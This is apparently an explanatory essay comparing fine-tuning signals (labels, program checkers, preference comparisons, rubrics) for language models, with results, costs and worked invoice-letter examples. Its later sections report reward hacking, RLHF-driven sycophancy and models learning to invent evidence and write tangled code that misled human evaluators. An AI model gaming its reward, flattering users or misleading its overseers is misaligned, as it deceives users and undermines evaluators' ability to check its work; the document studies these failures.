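| Essay | No | Usually | Probably, or demonstrations chosen by someone with taste | Yes |

For a sentiment label, a judge and a writer are equivalent. If a judge scores "positive" two points above "negative", the matching writer outputs "positive" 88% of the time, and converting one into the other takes a line of arithmetic. Anyone who can compare the two labels can also supply the right one. SFT is the recommended method under both accounts.

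A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find. A puzzle with 50 empty cells has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible fillings, and a program can check any of them by looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The common argument considers only that a properly made puzzle has one solution, and so would have a developer collect solved grids and run SFT. Many reasoning tasks are like Sudoku in this way. They also suit reinforcement learning better than the summaries did, because the developer doesn't have to train a judge on a limited set of comparisons. Each check by the program gives new information about an answer the model has just written, so the question about lost information doesn't arise.

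Having answers that are easy to check doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will add much. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic problems about diagnosing failures in AI model training, with a program to grade the answers. SFT on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score on the hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785. Sixty steps of GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on familiar kinds of problem, a gain indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar kinds. The remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every sample, so GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from. Sixty steps is a short run, but the result fits the prediction that a checker helps less once demonstrations have determined how the model answers.

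For an essay, judgements of quality are useful on both accounts, and on the simple-judge account a developer should use them to build a judge instead of training the writer on them directly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models to write open-ended text using pairwise judgements as the reward. The trained model beat its base model 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. The researchers had expected the larger model to improve more, because earlier work on checkable tasks found that the gap between judging and writing widens as models grow. Both comparisons are with base models, so they don't show how well SFT on good essays would have done.

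Preferring simple judges is also riskiest for essays. If readers value sound arguments and their favourite essays also happen to be long, a judge that rewards length is much simpler than one that rewards good argument, and it may fit a small set of comparisons almost as well.

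## Can open-ended tasks be given checkable rewards?

Writing a letter that tells a customer what she owes is an open-ended task, but parts of it have exact answers. A program can check the amount and the due date against the ledger, though the ledger can't be used to check the tone. Many tasks combine exact and open-ended parts like this, so a reward designed for one kind of task might also work on the other.

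### Swapping prompts and rewards

Most comparisons of RLVR with RLHF change both the prompts and the reward, because RLVR usually uses maths problems and a checker, while RLHF usually uses chat requests and a reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, with PPO on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition maths problems, general questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering) or chat requests. The reward came from either a checker or a reward model, which never saw the reference answers.

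| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| General questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| General questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
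| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| SFT on 5,000 maths solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT on 5,000 conversations | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

Training on the chat prompts with a reward model raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, almost as much as training on maths problems with a checker, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics. But on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on maths with a checker scored less than half as much as the one trained on chat.

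A checker gives the same reward to every correct response, however badly written, so it can't train a model to write better. A reward model can, but only if the prompts allow responses to differ in more than correctness. Switching to the reward model added 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the general questions but only 4 with the maths prompts, probably because two correct solutions to a competition problem are much alike.

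The maths gains seem to depend less on the training because the base model already had most of the ability. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 to 76.4, well over half of the full gain. AlpacaEval 2 kept rising with more prompts, from 34.8 at 1,000 to 46.4 at 3,000 and 61.2 at 5,000, though the larger sets also meant more training steps. Better formatting explains little of the maths improvement, because sound solutions with badly formatted answers made up only 1.8% of problems to begin with. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 20.0% after chat training.

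The checker's effect on chat is smaller than the table suggests. Before training, a quarter of the base model's responses on Arena-Hard ran to the length limit, and after maths training with a checker only 3% did. Much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2 may therefore come from learning to answer and stop. When Yin and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that could already hold a conversation, training with the checker raised its score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

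The poor scores in the two SFT rows aren't a fair test of imitation, because the SFT models learned from different datasets than the reinforcement learning models and made three passes through the data instead of fifteen. The maths SFT model scored 14.8 on recent AIME competitions, up from 7.7 and slightly above the 14.3 of the model trained with a checker. Its lower MATH500 score may be partly due to long solutions running into the test's length limit. LIMA showed that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can produce a good assistant, so the other SFT model's score of 2.6 on AlpacaEval 2 is probably due more to the choice of conversations than to the method.

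The reinforcement learning results are also limited to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that did not use extended reasoning. A language model judged the chat responses, and a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but the same ranking. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may itself encode correctness, which is the most important caveat for the common argument.

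The experiment therefore shows that preferences can improve performance on exact-answer tasks, but not that they are necessary. Training with the checker did as well on MATH500 as chat training with the reward model, and somewhat better on AIME, where chat training reached only 11.7. The best MATH500 score, 83.2, came from training on maths with the checker and then on chat with the reward model.

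### Similarity to a reference

The checker in that experiment looked only at the final answer. For a letter, a developer can instead compare the whole response with a good one that someone has already written, an idea Goldberg raised in 2023. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, did this with ordinary SFT datasets. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. A text encoder, which is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes each response and the reference. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

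reward = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum you get by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. If each list had two numbers and the reference were (3, 4), a response with the list (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while one with (4, −3) would score zero. Unlike the SFT loss, this reward doesn't penalise "Hello Ms Ortiz" much for differing from "Dear Ms Ortiz", because the two mean nearly the same thing.

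Wang and colleagues trained three models on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, Tülu 3's and Infinity Instruct. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates using a small encoder.

| Model and dataset | SFT | Similarity reward | SFT, then similarity reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, Tülu 3 | 4.1% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 7B, Tülu 3 | 8.3% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 32B, Tülu 3 | 14.1% | 19.1% | 19.4% |
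| Llama 8B, Infinity Instruct | 14.9% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 7B, Infinity Instruct | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 32B, Infinity Instruct | 37.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

The similarity reward beat SFT in four of the six cases, and using both beat SFT alone in all six. The combination used more computation, but no new human input. Still, the content of the references matters a great deal with either method, and changing the dataset made a bigger difference than replacing SFT with the similarity reward. For all three models, SFT on Infinity Instruct scored at least 10 points higher than SFT on Tülu 3's data.

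Similarity of meaning is a poor measure of whether a response gets the exact parts of a task right. On IFEval, which tests instructions a program can verify, such as a required length, the Llama model scored 58% after SFT on Tülu 3's data and only 21% with the similarity reward. Breaking such an instruction may hardly change what a response means. An encoder would probably also score "you owe £540" almost as highly as "you owe £450".

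A language model can compare responses with a reference more carefully. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first ran SFT on two models using responses from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote new responses and judged them in pairs, with DeepSeek's response as a reference, and the researchers used these judgments for DPO. The resulting models scored about 20 points higher on AlpacaEval than models trained only with SFT on the same references, roughly matching DPO with a trained reward model. Most of that gain didn't depend on showing the references to the judge, however, since a model that judged its own responses without them came within about 5 points.

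### Checking the parts of a reference

A developer can also break a reference into pieces that a program can check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at Huawei in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They had GPT-4o-mini write the references, list the key points a response should cover, and pick out the keywords that express each point. The keywords made up about 15% of each reference. GPT-4o-mini also wrote short programs to check style, such as length and formatting. During training, the reward was the average of a content score and a style score, and no model judged the responses.

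For each key point, the content score is

score = longest shared sequence / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the keywords in the reference are "overdue", "£450" and "30 June", in that order. A reply that uses them in the same order scores 3/3. If it puts "£450" before "overdue", the longest sequence it shares with the reference has two keywords, so it scores 2/3. If it repeats the whole set three times, it scores 3/9. When the researchers instead rewarded only the share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition, the model wrote bloated responses to collect keywords, and its average score on open-ended tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

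The table compares training methods for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The open-ended score is an average over five benchmarks.

| Training | Prompts | Open-ended tasks | Maths (MATH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 9.6 | 54.0 |
| SFT on the references | 10,000 | 26.7 | 59.6 |
| SFT on the references | 100,000 | 30.5 | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, random reward | 10,000 | 11.0 | 59.7 |
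| Reinforcement learning, reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, parts of the references | 10,000 | 31.1 | 60.6 |

Checking responses against parts of the references beat SFT on the same prompts by 4.4 points and the reward model by 2.3. Its 0.6-point lead over SFT on ten times as much data is negligible, but needing a tenth of the prompts is an advantage when good references are expensive. The method also combined well with RLVR. A model trained on 5,000 maths problems with an ordinary checker and 5,000 open-ended prompts with the reference checks did as well at maths as one trained on 10,000 maths problems, and came within half a point of the best open-ended score.

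In the random-reward row, rewards unrelated to the responses raised the maths score by almost 6 points but did very little for open-ended tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model didn't show the same gain, and its maths score fell by a point. Still, a small Qwen model can apparently improve at maths under a reward that contains no information. For Yin and colleagues' experiment, this means that similar maths scores under a checker and a reward model are weak evidence that the reward model recognises correct answers.

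### Written criteria

Another approach is to write down what a good response should do and have a language model check each point. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call the list of criteria for a prompt a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, and the simplest version of the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

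A rubric for the letter to Ms Ortiz might look like this, using the weights from the experiments.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States that she owes £450 | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gives the payment date | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Offers a phone number for questions | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids threatening legal action | Pitfall to avoid | 0.9 | Yes |

The letter earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. If the rubric had a single criterion, "the answer matches the key", the reward would be 1 or 0, as in RLVR. An exact-answer task is therefore the simplest case of rubric grading, and many open-ended tasks have exact answers among their criteria. One of the medical rubrics, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, requires both a particular dose over four hours and an explanation of why doctors correct the problem only partly at first.

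Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 of its prompts and held out 1,000 for testing. In the three rubric rows below, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up fixed weights for the criteria.

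| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating by a judge | 23.9% |
| Rating by a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a rubric or a reference answer raised the HealthBench score by about 8 points over a rating made with neither, and giving it both added another 4. All the models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the model trained by SFT on expert answers. But the test favoured the rubrics, because HealthBench also grades with criteria and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

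In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained with a strong judge as well as a weak one, because a model can learn to exploit a weak judge's mistakes. Strong judges preferred the trained model's responses when they used the rubrics, but preferred the responses from before training when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward a response for including something, and few penalise it for adding more. A letter to Ms Ortiz could likewise meet every criterion above and still bury the amount she owes under a page of account history.

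### Where the human judgement went

Each of these rewards depends on earlier decisions about what a good response looks like, although none required anyone to compare two responses during training.

| Reward | What someone decides beforehand | Who decided it in the experiments | What scores a new response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to a reference | Which responses to use as references | The people and models behind two public datasets | A text encoder |
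| Parts of a reference | The references, key points and style checks | GPT-4o-mini | Programs |
| Rubric | The criteria and their importance | Doctors, or models reading reference answers | A language model |
| Reward model | Which of two responses is better, many times over | People, with help from models | The reward model |

Poor decisions make the results worse. When the Huawei team replaced GPT-4o-mini with an older Llama model as the source of references and checks, the average open-ended score fell from 31.1 to 28.9. GPT-4o-mini's references probably also passed on preferences from its training, as other assistants' demonstrations do.

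Preference data can also supply the criteria. *RARE* (2026) describes methods that derive criteria by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, then discard any that favor the rejected ones. *Open Rubric System* (2026) refines its general criteria on a set of preferences, and its verdicts match human preferences better than those of ordinary reward models. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that learning criteria from preference labels or human annotations moves the bottleneck to that data.

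Open-ended tasks do not always need comparisons collected for the task. The doctors' rubrics are the clearest example, because the doctors said what they wanted without ranking any responses, and training on their criteria worked far better than SFT on expert answers. The claim that open-ended tasks need preference feedback is much more defensible if it means that human judgement about quality has to enter somewhere, as it does with demonstrations.

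Comparisons still have an advantage when people can recognise a better response without being able to explain why. A clerk might prefer one of two letters that meet all the same criteria, and a rubric can't include a reason nobody has thought of. The accounts department could therefore have a program check the amount and the date, use written criteria for the rest of the content, and ask clerks to compare a small sample of letters. If the clerks keep choosing letters with lower scores, the criteria are missing something.

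## What does each training signal cost, and how is it gamed?

If the accounts department uses a program to check the amounts and clerks to compare some of the letters, it needs to budget for both. Labels, checkers and comparisons differ in how much human time they take, how much computing the training needs and how the results go wrong. Published prices cover simple labels and comparisons fairly well but barely cover checkers.

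### The price of an example

Category labels are cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. The researchers paid them £9 an hour, which works out at about 19 seconds of paid time per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

Written answers cost more. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites estimates of 50 cents to $1 for a human-written training example and 67 cents for a human comparison. The first estimate comes from a project that collected short benchmark examples. A careful letter or a worked solution would probably cost much more, though there seems to be no comparable published price for either.

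Comparisons vary in price because people can make them quickly or carefully. Each comparison for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of open reward models, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute on average to record a judgement, and about six minutes when they also explained their reasons aloud. Checking whether an answer is right can cost more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people $1.50 to $3 to judge an answer within three minutes, and up to $9 to judge a program within ten.

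In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30. They divided an earlier project's bill for crowd workers by the number of samples it collected. The estimate is only a rough guide because those samples were conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, not comparisons. A comparison made entirely by models cost them 1 to 2 cents. They then tested what a fixed budget buys by training three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO.

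On general helpfulness, the synthetic comparisons gave most of their benefit in the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the gains levelled off. Human comparisons became competitive only at $13,000, where they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, they never matched the synthetic comparisons. Training on a small number of human comparisons also made one Qwen model worse. Its win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 to recover.

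A language model judged those results, and its judgements may favour data that another model labelled. Two of the researchers also judged 50 responses per task, and the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The low price of synthetic data also excludes the cost of any human judgement that went into training the models that made the data.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, it was better to spend most of the budget on comparisons, but not all of it. A set of 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as a set of 20,000 that was three quarters demonstrations. On school maths, spending even a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved the results by 15 to 20% over skipping SFT, because the base model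 often answered without writing out any steps.

### Computing, stability and expertise

For small models, running SFT or DPO costs very little compared with the data. Raghavendra and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to fine-tune on 10,000 examples. Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model has to write many responses during training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-ran part of Wen and colleagues' study, and each run used eight GPUs for about three days, or about 576 GPU-hours. The prompts contained whole short stories, so most tasks would need less.

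Reinforcement learning is also harder to get working, as the many failed PPO runs in the SuperHF experiments showed.

Most of a checker's cost comes upfront, when someone writes the program and looks for ways to fool it. After that, each check costs almost nothing. A program that compares an invoice total with an answer key takes minutes to write, but the key is itself a set of labels. Building a grader for medical cases requires doctors as well as programmers.

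| | Label | Checker's verdict | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human time per example | About 19 seconds for a category; no good figure for a long answer | Almost none; no published figure for writing and testing the checker | 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Price per example | 8 cents for a category; 50 cents to $1 for a short written example | No published figure | 10 cents to $1.30 |
| Computing | Low with SFT | High with reinforcement learning | Low with DPO, high with RLHF |
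| Stability of training | Usually good | Runs can collapse | Usually good with DPO, worse with PPO |
| Expertise | Someone who knows the answer | A programmer, and someone who can define "correct" | Someone who can tell which response is better |

### Copied mistakes

A model can't game the SFT loss, because the loss falls only when the model gives the labels a higher probability. But SFT trains the model to reproduce every label, including any mistakes. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) warns that the model "will replicate features that it finds in provided pairs".

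Random labelling mistakes do limited damage because the right answer is still the most common one, but consistent mistakes do more. Suppose 8% of the department's invoices come from a supplier that prints the total before tax in large type, and the clerks always record that number. The model will learn to record it too. If the same clerks labelled the test set, the model can score 100% while being right on only 92% of invoices. The department would find the error only if someone relabelled a sample without seeing the first label.

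Comparisons can be faulty too. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human dataset produced much worse models than another, even after they removed its duplicates and kept only relevant subjects. The Skywork team added 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller set and saw almost no improvement.

### A rising score and falling accuracy

Checkers fail when a model can satisfy them without doing the task. Verma's 2026 book, which describes training runs on a small budget, gives an example. Verma was training an agent to answer questions by searching for documents, and had found that rewarding only correct answers improved the agent's guessing but not its searching. So Verma changed the reward to also give points for using words from the retrieved documents in the answer, and to deduct points for making too many searches, repeating a search or writing a malformed command.

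Early in the run, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly about 26.8% of the time on held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent could earn the extra points by behaving like a careful researcher, whether or not its answer was right, and this was easier than being correct. The run later collapsed. Verma suspected that the responses were exceeding the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse happened again.

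The remedy was to make the extra points depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × extra points

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. A wrong answer has an F1 of 0, so it loses all the extra points. A perfect answer has an F1 of 1 and keeps 73% of them. The table applies both versions to Verma's accuracy figures, using invented values for the extra points and assuming for simplicity that every answer has an F1 of either 0 or 1.

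| Stage of the run | Right answers | Extra points per answer | Reward if the parts are added | Reward if extras depend on correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 26.8% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Step 1,000 | 19.9% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The agent can get a higher score under the first reward by doing the task worse, but not under the second. Verma reports that the gaming stopped after the switch to the second reward.

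This is one practitioner's run, and the extra terms caused the trouble, not the answer check. But a plain answer check may also fail to distinguish an agent that reads the documents from one that answers from memory. Verma points out that the two can be equally accurate, but the one relying on memory will then fail on anything it hasn't memorised.

### Flattery and length

A reward model learns from people's choices, so it also learns what sways them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. A reward model may also favour longer answers. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model trained against a reward model based on Stack Exchange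 votes wrote longer and worse answers.

The best-known case of a model flattering users is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user told the model they felt like a god and a prophet, and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model agree with a false belief more often. RLHF multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), so agreement becomes more common if the agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(reward/β) than the correcting ones. When β is large, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. When β is small, a few very high rewards can determine which group does.

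Suppose Ms Ortiz wrongly believes she has paid, and the model agrees with her in 30% of its replies. The reward model gives 0.5 to every reply that corrects her. Of the replies that agree, one in 20 is so warm that it scores 3, and the rest score 0. Replies that agree therefore average 0.15, which is less than the score for correcting her.

| Weight of the KL penalty, β | Share of replies that agree with her |
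| --- | --- |
| No reward training | 30% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 77% |

Light training makes the model slightly more honest, but heavier training makes it much less honest, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. Past some point, the reward keeps rising because the model has found responses that the reward model scores too highly.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They argue that a checker that favoured flattery would be wrongly specified. But a reward model that favours flattery may accurately reflect what people chose, so better statistics won't remove the problem.

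### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could teach a model to persuade people without making it more accurate. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Each model went through SFT and then PPO.

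For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model had written an answer before or after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes for a story question and could see the passage. They had ten minutes for a program and could run it. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

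| Task and reward | Mistaken judgements, before RLHF | Mistaken judgements, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, though the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. The story model had learned to invent plausible evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. The coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests,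 so its mistakes were harder to find.

A program supplied the reward in the programming experiment, so the result isn't about preferences. It shows that training with a checker can teach a model to mislead people if the checker accepts flawed answers as easily as people do.

Chandna and colleagues later found serious problems in the story experiments. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model, and in about 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. Because neither the model nor the reward models could reliably identify the right answer, training could teach the model little except how to sound right. In the replication, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

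They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, the full stories and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't improve, but may not fully explain why it gamed the reward. They didn't repeat the human study, the other story experiment or the programming training, although the code had also cut about a third of the programming prompts.

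Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They say that many companies also shorten inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check long documents. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF and didn't mention either restriction. The evaluators were misled, so the study shows that RLHF can train a model to persuade when the reward doesn't depend on the truth. It gives little evidence of how often this happens when the model and its judge have the information they need.

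### When nobody can check the answer

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is a strong reason to train on a trustworthy exact answer wherever one exists. For example, if the reward depends only on whether the invoice total matches the ledger, a model gets no reward for arguing persuasively for the wrong total.

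Comparisons are a reasonable substitute for written answers if people can judge a response reliably but couldn't have written it. The hardest tasks are those where people can neither write a good response nor judge one reliably. Suppose a model proposes a tax arrangement too intricate for tax advisers to assess. SFT on labels the advisers write would teach the model to copy their guesses, while RLHF on their comparisons would reward whichever proposal sounds better. Neither method is safe for such tasks as it stands, and a checker helps only if someone can define what it should check.

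People can judge some of these tasks if they have more time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the reference answers for the story questions. Researchers have also used models to help evaluators by breaking a task into parts, criticising an answer or debating each other. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of that work hadn't tested whether the help lets evaluators catch subtle, misleading errors.

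### How OpenAI divided the methods

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide for developers recommends SFT for classification, nuanced translation, producing content in a fixed format and correcting failures to follow instructions. It recommends DPO for summaries that focus on the right things and chat messages with the right tone. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a reasoning model against a grader that the developer defines. The guide recommends it for complex expert tasks, such as medical diagnosis or finding relevant passages in case law, and requires expert graders to agree on the ideal output.

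The documentation therefore splits tasks with exact answers between SFT and reinforcement learning, according to how much reasoning they need. It separates SFT from DPO less strictly. *Fine-Tuning Techniques* calls SFT a poor choice for tasks with subjective quality, but it also lists tone as something SFT can customise and recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses before DPO.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide adds that experts working independently should reach the same answer, the model must already succeed sometimes, and correct answers should be hard to guess. To make guessing harder, it suggests replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones or splitting broad categories into narrower ones. It advises starting with a few dozen to a few hundred examples, whereas the DPO guide suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

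The conditions are hard to meet, even in the guide's own example. The model answers questions about a company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review", so a random guess is right a third of the time. Half of the reward depends on this verdict and half on a written explanation, which another model grades. The guide adds the two halves, so a good explanation can earn points even when the verdict is wrong, as in Verma's first reward.

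OpenAI is now winding down the platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, new organisations lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can keep using each fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already, because it supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. The advice still applies to open models that developers train themselves.

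### Four tasks

| Task | Signal | Method | Likeliest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting invoice totals | The correct amount | SFT | Copying a consistent labelling mistake |
| Grading essays from 1 to 5 | Scores from several graders | SFT with a loss that counts distance | Copying the graders' habits, such as favouring length |
| Diagnosing from a case history | The confirmed diagnosis | SFT on worked cases, then RLVR | Guessing the commonest condition |
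| Replying to complaints | Comparisons, with a program checking the facts | SFT on good replies, then DPO | Flattery and padding |

Invoice totals are the easiest case. If reading a total takes about as long as labelling a comment, 2,000 labels would cost roughly $170. The department should use some of that money to pay a second clerk to relabel a sample. A program can also flag any invoice whose lines and tax don't add up to the recorded total.

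Essay grades depend on the grader, even though they look exact, so at least two graders should mark a shared set of essays. If longer essays tend to get higher marks, the model may learn to grade by length, and students will soon notice. A simple test is to pad some essays with repetition and see whether their grades rise. Comparisons between essays are worth paying for if the graders agree on them more often than on scores.

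For diagnosis, the label should come from a later test or the eventual outcome, because the first doctor's opinion may be wrong. A model that never reaches the right diagnosis will need SFT on worked cases first. If 60% of patients with a certain complaint have the same condition, a model that always gives that diagnosis gets 60% of the reward on those cases without using the patient's history. Training on a higher share of the rarer conditions reduces the reward for this strategy, and a penalty for wrong answers encourages the model to request more tests. Doctors should also read some of the reasoning, since the checker grades only the final diagnosis.

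Replies to complaints have no single right answer, so someone has to judge them. If the department can afford fewer than 1,000 examples, Raghavendra and colleagues' results suggest spending the whole budget on good example letters and using SFT alone. With a larger budget, the department could buy 1,000 human comparisons for about $1,300, by Banerjee and colleagues' estimate. Clerks should compare letters of similar length and have the ledger open, or they may prefer a long, apologetic letter that wrongly tells Ms Ortiz she owes nothing.
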